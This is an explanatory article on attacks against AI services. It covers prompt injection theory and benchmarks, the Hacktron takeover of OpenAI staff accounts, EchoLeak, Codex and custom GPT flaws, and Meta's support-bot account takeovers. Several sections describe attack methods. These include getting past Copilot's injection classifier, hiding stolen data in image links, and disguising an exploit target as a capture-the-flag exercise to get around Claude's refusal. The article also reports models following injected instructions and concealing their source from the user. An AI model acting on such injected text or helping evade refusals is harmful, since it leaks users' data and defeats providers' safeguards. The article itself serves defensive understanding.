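# Platform breaches, model manipulation and account bans in AI services

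## What an AI service consists of and the ways to attack it

An AI service lets people and businesses use a large language model over the internet. The model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that answers written requests. The provider is the company that runs the model and offers access to it, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT or Anthropic with Claude. A customer is any person or organisation with an account, including a business that builds its own product on the model.

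People attack AI services to read someone else's data, to use the model at someone else's expense, to get help that the provider refuses to give, or to make an assistant act against its owner's interests. Some attackers break into the provider's computers, while others only type into the chat box or leave a document where the model will read it. News reports tend to call all of this hacking, although the failures occur in different places and different people have to fix them.

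### One request, from sign-in to logs

Suppose a letting agency has built an assistant for its staff on a provider's model. An employee asks it to summarise the morning's emails and put any viewings in the calendar.

The request needs an account. The employee signs in to the assistant with a password, and the agency's software uses an API key, a secret string that gives it access to the model and identifies the account to bill. Anyone who copies the key can run requests at the agency's expense, and those requests look to the provider like the agency's own. A stolen password or login session may be worth more, because it can open saved conversations and any mailbox the user has linked.

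The request then reaches the provider's web application or its API (application programming interface, which receives requests from other software). This is ordinary software, with login pages, billing, a database of past conversations and internal tools for staff. A flaw here can expose the records of many customers or give an outsider the powers of an employee.

The next part is the safety filters, which are usually separate from the model and check incoming requests and often outgoing answers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Someone who gets past a filter receives an answer that the provider meant to withhold, but this alone doesn't give them access to anyone else's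 data.

The model receives the agency's standing instructions, the employee's request and the text of the emails as one long sequence, and anyone who wrote part of it has some chance of steering the output. A thief could also steal the weights, the file of numbers that training produced. With a copy of the weights and enough computing power, the thief can run the model without an account, and the provider can't filter or log how it is used.

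A model on its own only produces text, so the harm it can do depends on the tools and data connected to it, here a mailbox and a calendar. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) applies an idea from older security work, that an attacker needs both a source, meaning a way to influence the system, and a sink, meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The letting agency's assistant has both, since any stranger can write to the inbox and the assistant can presumably send mail.

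The last part is the logs. The provider can record prompts, answers and accounts, and the agency can record what its own tools did. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic retains data to catch new attacks and abuse spread over many requests, logs every time a person looks at it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. Logs are also a target, because a thief with access to them may be able to get the agency's emails a second time or erase evidence of the attack.

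Different companies may run these parts, and who is responsible for what is disputed. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project at the standards body OASIS, distinguishes eight kinds of party. It has separate entries for whoever trains the model, whoever serves it, whoever supplies the computing platform and whoever builds the application.

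### Break-ins, stolen keys and manipulated models

Platform compromise is unauthorised access to the provider's own servers, code, staff accounts, stored data or model weights. For example, an intruder might trick one of the provider's engineers into revealing a password, then use it to copy customers' conversations.

Credential theft means taking a customer's API key, password or login session and using the service as that customer. For example, a programmer might accidentally publish code that contains an API key, and a stranger could then use it to run up the programmer's bill. The stranger doesn't have to breach the provider's systems, because the requests carry a valid key.

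Model manipulation means using the text or files a model receives to make it act against its provider's or user's intentions, without breaking into the systems that run it. Its forms differ in who writes the text and what the text overrides.

- In a **jailbreak**, the user works against the model's trained refusals. Someone asks how to pick a neighbour's lock, gets a refusal, and asks again for the same thing as a scene in a novel.
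- In a **direct prompt injection**, the user overrides the instructions of the developer who built the application. CoSAI cites a customer who got a car dealership's chatbot to agree to sell a 2024 Chevy Tahoe for $1.
- In an **indirect prompt injection**, the instructions sit in content that the model reads while working for somebody else. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the case of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening software to approve it for interview. David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

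Sources disagree on what "prompt injection" means. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term only for attacks by someone other than the user or the AI, which excludes the car buyer. AWS Labs' *Prompt Injection and Jailbreak*, from Amazon's cloud business, has the user doing the injecting and classes injection as a type of jailbreak. Who wrote the offending text is the main fact about such an attack, so a report that uses either term also needs to state it.

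"The AI was hacked" is worse, because it fits every example above, and these need different responses. The engineer's stolen password requires new credentials and a search of the provider's servers. The leaked key needs to be cancelled, and the CV requires a change in what the screening software may decide on its own. A customer who hears only that the AI was hacked cannot tell whether their data was at risk.

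Attacks that enter by the same route can also belong to different categories. A chat box is a field on a web page, and David C points out that an innocent-looking field has long been enough to let an attacker extract a whole database or run code on the server. An attack through the chat box can exploit a failure in ordinary code, such as a page that mishandles what a visitor types or a bug in the program that opens uploaded files. In these cases, the model may never have processed the text. Conversely, a manipulated model with access to a database can damage it even if the database software has no flaw.

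### Why a model has no firm line between instructions and data

SQL injection is an older problem of the same kind. Suppose the letting agency's website looks up tenants by surname, and its code builds the database command by pasting in whatever the visitor typed. A visitor can then change what the command does by typing a fragment of SQL, the language of database commands. The proper fix is a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a gap, such as "SELECT phone FROM tenants WHERE surname = ?", and supplies the surname separately. The database treats whatever fills the gap as a surname, even if it looks like a command.

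The fix for SQL injection works because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that natural language has no such grammar. Developers also train models to follow instructions wherever these appear. For a model, "there is only ever 'next token'", as David C puts it, because it takes in a single row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one.

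Developers wrap each part of the text in tags that give its role, such as user or tool output, and train the model to give some roles more authority than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the model keeps track of these tags internally. They wrapped identical web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to recover the tag from the model's internal activity. Then they ran the classifier on a conversation about gardening. Passages of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% on average with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the entire conversation tagged as the user's words, so the style of the text had outweighed its tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that acts through tools) leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion between roles was lowest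 to 70% where it was highest.

Better training might narrow that gap. Whether it could ever close it is the subject of a proof by Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. They show that no defence working wholly inside a model of the usual design can guarantee perfect prevention. One step concerns the best possible guess at whether a given internal representation came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both are equally likely beforehand, the smallest achievable error is

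½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two sets of representations have the same distribution to 1 when they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, the best guesser is still wrong one time in twenty. For single tokens entering the model some overlap is certain, because the word "please" turns into the same numbers whoever typed it. Deeper in the network, where context has changed the numbers, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not derive it, so this step is less secure exactly where it matters most. Another step is that a finite amount of training cannot check the endless ways of encoding one request. The theorem also gives no failure rate. "Not perfect" covers one failure in ten and one in ten billion.

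Success rates for indirect prompt injection have to come from tests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times, at least occasionally against every model, with rates ranging from 0.5% on the most resistant to 8.5% on the least. Later models do better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a success rate of 0.1% for a single attempt and 1.0% within 15 attempts, on a benchmark that reuses attacks from such competitions. The best model from another company had a rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give false confidence about new ones. It also notes that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes,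 and at a rate of 0.1% that would still compromise about one assistant.

Filters on incoming text offer limited protection. OpenAI reproduces a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that reads like a dull office email about restructuring, with action items, and worked in half of the tests. OpenAI argues that spotting such a message is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), delimiters and role labels are good practice but not a hard security boundary. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

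Some researchers are trying to build the missing separation between instructions and data into the model. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the numerical representation of data, so that the same word is represented by different numbers when it is data and when it is an instruction. This directly addresses the overlap in the proof, and it improves separation without guaranteeing it. Other researchers enforce the separation outside the model. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) converts untrusted text into restricted types of data before it can influence the agent's actions. A field that accepts only a date, for example, cannot hold an instruction. This is the closest equivalent to the parameterised query, and it suits tasks where the agent needs only a date or a number. Even complete separation would not stop every attack, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*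 (2026) points out, because false data, such as the wrong bank details on an invoice, can do damage without giving any instructions.

David C therefore advises treating the model as a deputy that outsiders will sometimes talk into misusing its powers, and limiting those powers. He passes on the rule that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges while it does so. An assistant reading mail from strangers would then lose the tools that no stranger should have. This would restrict the letting agency's assistant in its main job, which is to read strangers' mail and act on it.

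### Five questions for any incident

The labels help, but real incidents often fit more than one. For example, an attacker may use a stolen key to pay for a jailbreak, or use a manipulated model to reach a badly protected server. Five questions help distinguish one incident from another.

1. **Whose access did the attacker use?** It may be the attacker's own account, a customer's, or a staff member's. In an indirect injection it is the victim's, exercised by the victim's own assistant.
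2. **Which component failed?** There may be several. CoSAI works through a chatbot that leaks personal data after a prompt injection, and finds controls to examine in the model, the platform, the application and the deploying organisation. It replaces "whose fault is this?" with the question of which layer's controls failed and who has to repair each.
3. **What did the attacker expose or change?** A forbidden answer, a large bill, one mailbox and a million stored conversations are very different losses.
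4. **What repaired it?** A corrected line of code closes a flaw for good, and cancelling a key ends that key's use. Retraining a model usually makes the same trick less likely to work, which is a weaker kind of repair.
5. **Who could have seen it happening?** The provider sees traffic across many accounts but may see little of what a customer's tools do afterwards; the customer has the reverse view. David C recommends logging tool and API calls, including the failed ones, because an attacker will probably need several tries to get an injection right, and the early failures may be the only warning.

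## The July 2026 takeover of OpenAI staff accounts

On 25 July 2026, three security researchers took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and used them to propose a change to OpenAI's internal code. The researchers, Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, work at Hacktron, a startup that uses AI to look for security flaws. They told OpenAI the same day, and OpenAI confirmed a fix that night.

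The fullest account is their own, *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), published under their online names, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob. OpenAI paid them for part of the finding, but The Hacker News reported on 19 September that OpenAI had not publicly described the flaw in its login system. Most of the detail therefore comes from the three and their company, Hacktron, which sells security testing. Hacktron also does business with OpenAI, and a banner on its website announces that OpenAI is partnering with it to find vulnerabilities. *Pwning OpenAI Atlas*, by Pedhapati and sudi, on the same website, describes another bug in an OpenAI product.

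### From a forum upload to the code repository

OpenAI's help forum runs on Discourse, an open-source forum program whose makers also host the site. Visitors can log in through a "Sign in with OpenAI" button. The researchers guessed that whoever controlled the forum might be able to use that login to reach OpenAI's other services, and on 23 July they started looking for a way in.

They found one in how Discourse handles images. The component that Discourse normally uses to check uploads can't read HEIF, the default format for iPhone photos, so Discourse passes those files to a conversion program that decodes them with a library named libheif. Any forum member could therefore give libheif a file they had made themselves, and the copy on the forum's server had a heap buffer overflow. A decoder sets aside a block of memory for the image it is unpacking, and if the block is too small, it writes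 past the end and over whatever is stored next to it. Often the program crashes, but an attacker who controls what gets overwritten may be able to make the server run their own commands, which is known as remote code execution.

rootxharsh and colleagues found that libheif's developers had changed the faulty code the year before the attack, without documenting the change as a security fix. *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto* (Cornelißen, 2026) dates the public security notice to 19 May 2026. Discourse's software came packaged with Debian, a version of Linux that keeps older releases of its components and copies security fixes into them. At the time of the attack, Debian 12 and Debian 13 both still shipped a vulnerable libheif. The May notice rated the bug's severity at 7.1 out of 10. Discourse later rated it 8.8, according to *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did* (Trent, 2026),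 perhaps because any forum member can reach the bug.

Between 05:00 and 06:00 UTC on 25 July, the researchers were running commands on the forum's server and had administrator rights there. On its own, this breach would have harmed little beyond the forum.

The flaw that exposed OpenAI itself was in its identity service. Under single sign-on, a site sends its visitor to a central service, which checks who they are and sends back proof of identity. That proof should work only on that site. According to Trent, an attacker on the forum's server could turn the proof OpenAI had issued there into a working session in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The attack worked on anyone who had logged in to the forum, without the victim clicking on anything. The researchers class the flaw as a misconfiguration, since the login granted more access than a forum login should. By their account, a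 break-in at any other service behind the same login would have had the same result.

The researchers needed no further flaw after that. OpenAI employees had connected Codex to GitHub, the service that holds the company's code, so a stolen Codex session gave the researchers that employee's access. They used one such session to open a pull request, a proposed edit that others can review before it takes effect, in the large internal repository `openai/openai`. The edit was to a README file, which normally contains only a description of a project.

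### What they reached, and how quickly OpenAI closed it

The researchers say they chose a pull request because it proved their access without showing them anything sensitive. Beyond the forum and the staff accounts, they mostly list what an attacker could have done. Staff and customers can connect GitHub, Slack and email to ChatGPT, and a malicious attacker could have tried all three. Hacktron's *HEIF Heist*, a site about the wider research, lists a dump of OpenAI's private repositories among the things the bug "could have allowed". No published account says that the researchers reached any model weights.

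CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* reported that the researchers had been able to retrieve key data on where OpenAI stores and manages its source code. That is hard to reconcile with their claim to have learned nothing sensitive. OpenAI could presumably check its logs to find out which account is right. The headline is also misleading, because the researchers got into accounts on the service around ChatGPT's model and did not attack the model itself.

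On 25 July, between 08:00 and 10:00 UTC, the team filed its first report through Bugcrowd, the company that runs OpenAI's bounty programme. The staff takeover and the pull request followed between 13:30 and 15:30, to show how serious the problem was. The researchers then added the result to their report, wrote to friends at OpenAI and stopped testing. OpenAI confirmed its fix at 22:49, roughly 14 hours after the first report. The "72 hours" in news stories runs from the team's first look at the forum to when it reached the repository.

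Discourse received its own report the same day, a Saturday. It had a fix ready on Monday and published a security notice on Tuesday.

### Why a patch closed the hole and a ban would not have

The takeover was a platform compromise. An image decoder and a login service failed, and the attack would have worked the same way if the company behind the forum had been in another industry. Codex carried out requests that a signed-in employee could have made.

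OpenAI was also able to fix the login flaw for every account holder at once by changing the login on its own servers. The image bug took more work. Discourse patched the forums it hosts, but anyone who runs Discourse on their own server has to rebuild the installation, because an update through the web interface may leave the old libheif in place. Libheif's developers had corrected their code long before July, but this did not protect the forum. Someone also has to recognise such a correction as a security fix, package it and install it, and here the process stalled before installation.

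The login repair prevents an intruder in the forum from reaching staff accounts. If OpenAI had only replaced the image library, the next bug in the forum would have exposed those accounts again. Hacktron reports related attacks on Slack, Meta, GitHub Enterprise and the web framework Next.js, across several generations of libheif, and expects more memory errors in such decoders. It advises operators to update and to decode images in a sandbox, a disposable environment that contains nothing worth stealing. Discourse added a sandbox along with its patch.

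In May 2026, The Hacker News reported, malware spread through TanStack, a collection of open-source programming tools, and reached the devices of two OpenAI employees. The attackers got into a limited set of internal code repositories and took some credentials from them, though OpenAI said that no user data or production systems were affected. OpenAI isolated the devices and the employees' identities. When the provider has no faulty code of its own to correct, as in this case, the repair consists largely of finding out what the attackers took and making it unusable.

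If OpenAI had responded to Hacktron by banning the researchers' accounts instead, the Discourse flaw would have remained. Hacktron describes the flaw as "authenticated", meaning the attacker must be logged in, so there was an account to ban. But anyone can register at a public forum, so someone else could have exploited the same flaw. Later in the day, a ban would have affected the wrong people, because by then the activity came from the employees' own accounts. To a monitoring system, it would have looked like a staff member asking Codex to edit a README.

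Ending the employees' sessions would have been more useful, because it would have cut off the intruders' access, at least until someone logged in to the compromised forum again. That could have given engineers time to work on the fix. But somebody would first have had to notice the intrusion. Trent reports that, according to Hacktron, only Shopify noticed anything during the campaign against image decoders, even though the researchers sent thousands of malformed images and crashed the programs that processed them.

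### Claude as the tool and OpenAI as the target

Claude, which most headlines put first, did a substantial part of the work. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a copy of the Discourse software and asked it to inspect libheif, and it found that some security fixes were missing. It then wrote an exploit that worked only with a standard memory protection switched off, but over several sessions it failed to produce one that was reliable against Discourse's real configuration. Anthropic released Opus 5 on the evening of 24 July. According to Trent, a new session with that model produced a working exploit in about three hours, and the researchers then adapted it to the type of processor that Discourse uses.

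The three researchers themselves chose OpenAI, suspected the login before they could test it, traced the path of an uploaded image, found the identity flaw and decided where to stop. By contrast, OpenAI's own test agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone choosing it as a target. *Дослідники використали Claude з Anthropic для злому OpenAI* (Сизов, 2026) quotes Matt Fredrikson, who runs the AI security company Gray Swan, as saying that anyone could use these tools to break into a company like OpenAI for $200 a month. The price is about right, since the entire image-decoder campaign cost under $3,000 in model use. But "anyone" seems too strong, because the researchers had looked into Discourse before, knew it was a hard target and so went after one of its dependencies.

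The incident involved two providers. OpenAI ran the login that exposed its employees' accounts. Nobody broke into Anthropic's systems, but its model helped the researchers, which raises the question of whether it should have. Trent reports that Claude refused to write exploits against live remote systems, so the researchers gave it a stand-in target that resembled a capture-the-flag exercise, a type of hacking contest. This comes close to a jailbreak, because the researchers got around a trained refusal by disguising the purpose of their request. The incident may therefore have involved some manipulation of Anthropic's model, which OpenAI could neither see nor stop.

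Anthropic might have had difficulty recognizing the attack from the sessions, which involved Discourse, a widely used open-source program, running on the researchers' own machines. Someone defending a Discourse forum might well have made much the same requests until the exploit left the test environment.

A ban by Anthropic might have slowed the researchers, since the older model had failed and the newer one succeeded, but it would hardly have ended the project. In the wider campaign, Hacktron also used OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol, and it says that an agent built on a model of that class cut the time needed to develop an attack to between one and three days.

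### Two flaws reached through the product itself

Hacktron got in through a forum that most ChatGPT users never visit. The definition of platform compromise is harder to apply to attacks that go through the AI product, because they can easily be mistaken for cases where someone fooled the model.

One such attack involved Codex. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026), Codex carries out its tasks in containers, closed-off environments that OpenAI manages. The container copies the customer's code from GitHub, where it identifies itself with a short-lived token. Programmers keep parallel versions of a project in named branches. Phantom Labs, the research arm of the security company BeyondTrust, found that a specially written branch name could include a command that the system would run. This is the same mistake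 as pasting a visitor's surname into a database query, except that the text ends up in an operating-system command.

In testing, the researchers got the system to reveal GitHub tokens in plain text. According to Hackread's *OpenAI Codex Vulnerability Allowed Attackers to Steal GitHub Tokens*, an attacker could also have spread the attack by making the malicious branch the default in a shared project. Anyone who then opened the project would have had their credentials stolen. Phantom Labs reported the flaw on 16 December 2025, OpenAI then released a hotfix, and the findings became public on 30 March 2026.

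*OpenAI Codex Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Credentials via Command Injection* (Apostol, 2026) locates the flaw in the step where the cloud service creates the task, so how the model interpreted the branch name was irrelevant. The attack resembles indirect prompt injection because a stranger leaves text in a shared place, the victim's agent picks it up, and a secret leaks. A branch name consisting of an English sentence that asks the model to print its token would be a prompt injection, and correcting the faulty command would not prevent it. Because the same text field can carry both attacks, an investigator has to find out which component acted on the text.

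The definition is a slightly awkward fit here because the stolen tokens gave access to customers' repositories, not OpenAI's own systems. The label still applies if it depends on whose component failed, which was OpenAI's, regardless of who lost what.

The other flaw was in custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users configure themselves. A custom GPT can call outside web services at addresses its builder supplies. This allowed server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to fetch an address that only the server should be able to reach. Machines in a cloud data centre have such an address, which provides the credentials they use to identify themselves to the rest of the cloud. CyberMaterial's *ChatGPT flaw exposed core infrastructure* reports that a researcher obtained one of these credentials, a token for ChatGPT's identity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. An attacker might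 have been able to use it to get into OpenAI's internal services. The researcher reported the flaw through the bounty programme, and OpenAI rated it "high severity" and patched it quickly.

Training the model to be more suspicious would have made no difference in either case, though it would have helped against EchoLeak, an email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data by deceiving the model.

Other incidents combine model manipulation with a software flaw. The Hacker News describes a case in ChatGPT, discovered by the security company Check Point, in which one malicious prompt could turn an ordinary conversation into a hidden channel for sending out messages and uploaded files. The channel bypassed ChatGPT's guardrails against sending data out by using the underlying Linux environment. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 20 February 2026, and there is no evidence that anyone had exploited it. The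 fix closed that channel but doesn't stop people from writing such prompts.

AgentForger, a flaw that Zenity Labs found in ChatGPT's workspace agents, combined a conventional web bug with the actions of an AI agent. An employee who clicked on a phishing link could unknowingly create an agent with the employee's own access and with approvals switched off. The attack used a forged web request, which exploits a very old type of bug, but the damage would have come from the agent following its instructions. OpenAI had fixed the bug by 8 June 2026.

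### What OpenAI pays researchers to report

OpenAI's bounty rules make a similar distinction. The company has run a bug bounty since April 2023 (OpenAI, 2023) and currently asks for reports of "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws you discover in our systems". The Codex and custom GPT flaws easily fit that description. In March 2026 OpenAI added a Safety Bug Bounty for misuse and safety problems that could do real harm, "even if they don’t meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". Manipulation of a model that involves no faulty code would presumably belong there. Separate programmes make sense if the reports need different people to act on them, since an engineer can fix a login service in an afternoon, but making a model less susceptible to manipulation takes longer.

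Part of Hacktron's attack chain fell outside the rules of OpenAI's bounty programme. Сизов writes that the team carried out the attack as part of the programme, but OpenAI disputes that. In a comment on the award, reproduced by rootxharsh and colleagues, OpenAI says that the programme explicitly excluded testing against the forum and that the money "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse".

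Hacktron received $6,500. CyberMaterial puts OpenAI's maximum for critical vulnerabilities at $100,000 and the recent average at less than $800, so the award was well above average but low for the access Hacktron had gained. Trent complains about the gap between the bounty and the value of the code, and cites a commentator who thought a malicious buyer would have paid far more. That is probably true of many bounties. A company can't outbid every criminal, and it relies on researchers who would not sell to one.

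The exclusion of the forum seems more awkward. Another company owns the servers, so OpenAI may not be able to invite strangers to attack them, but attackers don't follow OpenAI's scope rules. A researcher who followed them could have studied the login service from outside, but could not have broken into the forum to find out what a forum login gave access to.

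## EchoLeak, the email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider steal a company's data by sending an email to one of its employees. Aim Labs, then the research department of the security company Aim Security, reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025 and published it in June, after Microsoft had fixed it. It is listed in the public register of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711. Unlike the takeover of OpenAI's staff accounts, the attack depended on deceiving a model, but it also needed gaps in the ordinary software around the model.

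Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. As Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Copilot answers an employee's question by searching their mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, and adding relevant passages to the prompt. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation. Microsoft ran the service, using OpenAI's GPT-4 as the model. Only employees can question Copilot, but anyone who knows an employee's address can email text to the mailbox it searches.

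### From the inbox to the attacker's server

Microsoft had placed a classifier in front of the model, trained to catch text containing instructions for an AI. Aim Labs got past it by writing the instructions as if for the human recipient and never mentioning AI or Copilot. Ravia writes that this was easy, and blames a shortage of realistic examples for training such classifiers. More examples might help, but many legitimate office emails also consist of instructions to the recipient.

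The email then had to come up in a search, and the attacker couldn't know what the employee would ask. Aim Labs wrote a long email with sections on common office topics, such as leave of absence and onboarding, and repeated the instructions in each. If an employee asked Copilot about leave, the attacker's text could end up in the prompt next to the company's real policy, even if the employee had not opened the email.

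The model followed the attacker's instructions, picking out the most sensitive information in the prompt and adding it to a web address the attacker owned. The attacker could get anything in the prompt, including the earlier conversation and any files Copilot had fetched. The attacker could also tell the model not to mention the email in its answer, so the employee had no hint of where the text came from.

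Copilot couldn't send emails, so Aim Labs used an image to get the data out. A browser loads an image by requesting its address, and if the address includes a secret, whoever runs the server can read the secret in the server's log. To prevent such leaks, Microsoft had made Copilot delete outside links from its answers and had allowed its web page to load images only from approved domains. Aim Labs got past the link filter with a less common way of writing a link, then used a Teams service on an approved domain that would fetch an outside address on request. The employee's browser contacted Microsoft's server, which then contacted the attacker's. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), this would have looked to the employee like a broken link or image.

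Ravia calls EchoLeak the first "zero-click" vulnerability in a major AI application. The victim didn't have to click on anything, but did have to ask Copilot something that brought up the email. Simon Willison, in a blog post that borrows Ravia's title, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes the attack as an extended variant of thefts already seen in a dozen products, where the data left when someone clicked a link. He considers it another case of the "lethal trifecta", in which a system combines private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. Microsoft could realistically remove only the way to send data out, because employees use Copilot to search private files and deal with outside mail.

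### Severity, repair and exploitation

Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that both records describe a flaw that an attacker can exploit over the network without privileges or any action by the user. The scores presumably differ because Microsoft and the database made different judgments about how far the damage spreads.

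INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, formally classifies the flaw as command injection. That category fits the Codex branch-name flaw better, because there an ordinary program ran the attacker's text as a command. In Copilot, a model read the attacker's text and followed its instructions, with no unprotected command line involved.

By Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Microsoft began repairs by April 2025, finished them on its own servers in May, and published its notice on 11 June. Customers didn't have to do anything. The repair took about four months, whereas OpenAI closed its login flaw on the day it received the report. OpenAI had one faulty login to correct, while Microsoft had to deal with several gaps and a model that would continue to process email from strangers. Reddy and Gujral say Microsoft's changes remove the troublesome links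 and images from outside content and reportedly let customers restrict Copilot's use of external messages. Ravia says no administrator setting would have prevented the attack before the repair. Only Microsoft could fix the service, but it is harder to decide how to divide the blame among Microsoft, OpenAI and the customer.

Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real company. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said this, and Aim Labs knew of no affected customers. Microsoft would have held most of the evidence, since a customer's own records might show little more than an employee's question and a request to a Teams address.

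A similar attack, ShadowLeak, would have been even harder for a customer to see. It used visually hidden instructions in an email to target ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which can read a user's Gmail and browse the web. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the research agent sent the data from the service's side, so the user's browser and their company's monitoring software might have recorded nothing. OpenAI received the report in June 2025 and had a fix in place by early August. As with EchoLeak, there is no public evidence of victims.

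### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate permissions and uses them for someone who lacks them. Suppose an office print server can open every file in the company and prints whichever one staff request. A temp who isn't allowed to open the payroll file can get a copy by asking the server to print it, without breaking in or borrowing a password. The usual fix is for the server to check whether the person asking is allowed to read the file.

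The request in EchoLeak would have passed that check. The question came from an employee who was allowed to read the files, and the attacker's instructions arrived in the same prompt as retrieved text. Ravia compares the model to a type of Unix program that runs with its owner's privileges, whoever starts it. He calls the fault an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions in untrusted text made the model use trusted data without the user's consent.

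The attacker didn't have to break into a Microsoft server, and nobody stole a password or login session. The Teams service fetched an address, as it did for other callers, and Copilot read only what the employee could read. Confidential data would still have reached the attacker, and if one of the files had contained an API key, the attacker could have obtained it too.

Microsoft also had no malicious customer to suspend. Aim Labs' attack worked from any email address, so the attacker didn't need a Copilot account and could have switched addresses if Microsoft had blocked the sender. The only account in the logs belonged to the employee, who had asked a normal question and probably had no history of misuse. Suspending that account would have stopped the employee's data from leaking, but the employee would have lost the assistant, and any colleague who had received the same email would have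 remained exposed.

### Instagram accounts and Meta's support assistant

In spring 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to let them in. Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* calls this assistant a confused deputy too, a term it traces to the 1980s. The attack was much simpler than EchoLeak, and the main fault was probably elsewhere.

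Meta (2026) announced in March that the assistant could act on requests as well as answer questions. The actions, which included resetting passwords and updating profile settings, were available on Facebook immediately and would come to Instagram "in the future". Meta also said it had started offering the assistant, in selected cases in the US and Canada, to people who couldn't log in to their Facebook or Instagram accounts. So at least some Instagram users could already use it for account recovery, although Meta's *Customer support* page described the assistant's actions, including password resets, as "coming soon to Instagram".

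Krebs on Security (2026) describes the method shown in a video that pro-Iranian hackers posted on Telegram. The attacker used a VPN to appear to be near the target's home town, started a password reset, opened a chat with the assistant and asked it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a code to that address, and the attacker could use it to set a new password. The request quoted in 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first report of the affair, is a few plain sentences with no hidden text or role play. The hijacked accounts included those of the Obama White House, the cosmetics retailer Sephora and the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member.

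Meta told the state of Maine that 20,225 people were affected. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. The true number may be lower, because Meta's count could include some account owners who had reset their own passwords.

Accounts of the cause differ. Experts interviewed for Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026) classed the attack as prompt injection. One of them, Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift, blamed the architecture, in which the model had "privileged actions without privileged access controls". Willison (2026) thought the case hardly qualified as prompt injection, and that Meta's mistake was to give a support bot the power to complete an account takeover in one go.

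Meta says in a notice quoted by SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* that the tool "functioned as intended" but that a bug in a separate code path skipped a check. The system should have rejected requests whose email address differed from the one on the account, but it sent the reset link without comparing them.

This explanation is convenient for a company promoting AI support, but Meta made it in a formal statement to a state authority, and the repair is consistent with it. According to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, Meta disabled the chatbot, removed the faulty code path and began checking its other chatbots. If Meta is right, the identity check was the main failure, because a web form or a human agent using the same code would also have sent the link to the wrong person. The assistant's permissions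 were a secondary failure, since an assistant that could only explain the recovery process would never have reached the faulty code.

The model's share of the fault is harder to judge, because Meta declined to give Reuters more details. A model better at detecting suspicious requests might have refused some of them. But a company shouldn't rely on a model's judgement to establish who owns an account when comparing two email addresses would be enough. Although it involved a chat window, the case therefore has more in common with the Codex branch name case than with EchoLeak.

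Unlike Copilot users, Instagram users could protect themselves by turning on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof at login, such as a code sent to a phone. The hackers said their method failed on accounts that used it, and Meta also said in its notice that this protection blocked the final login.

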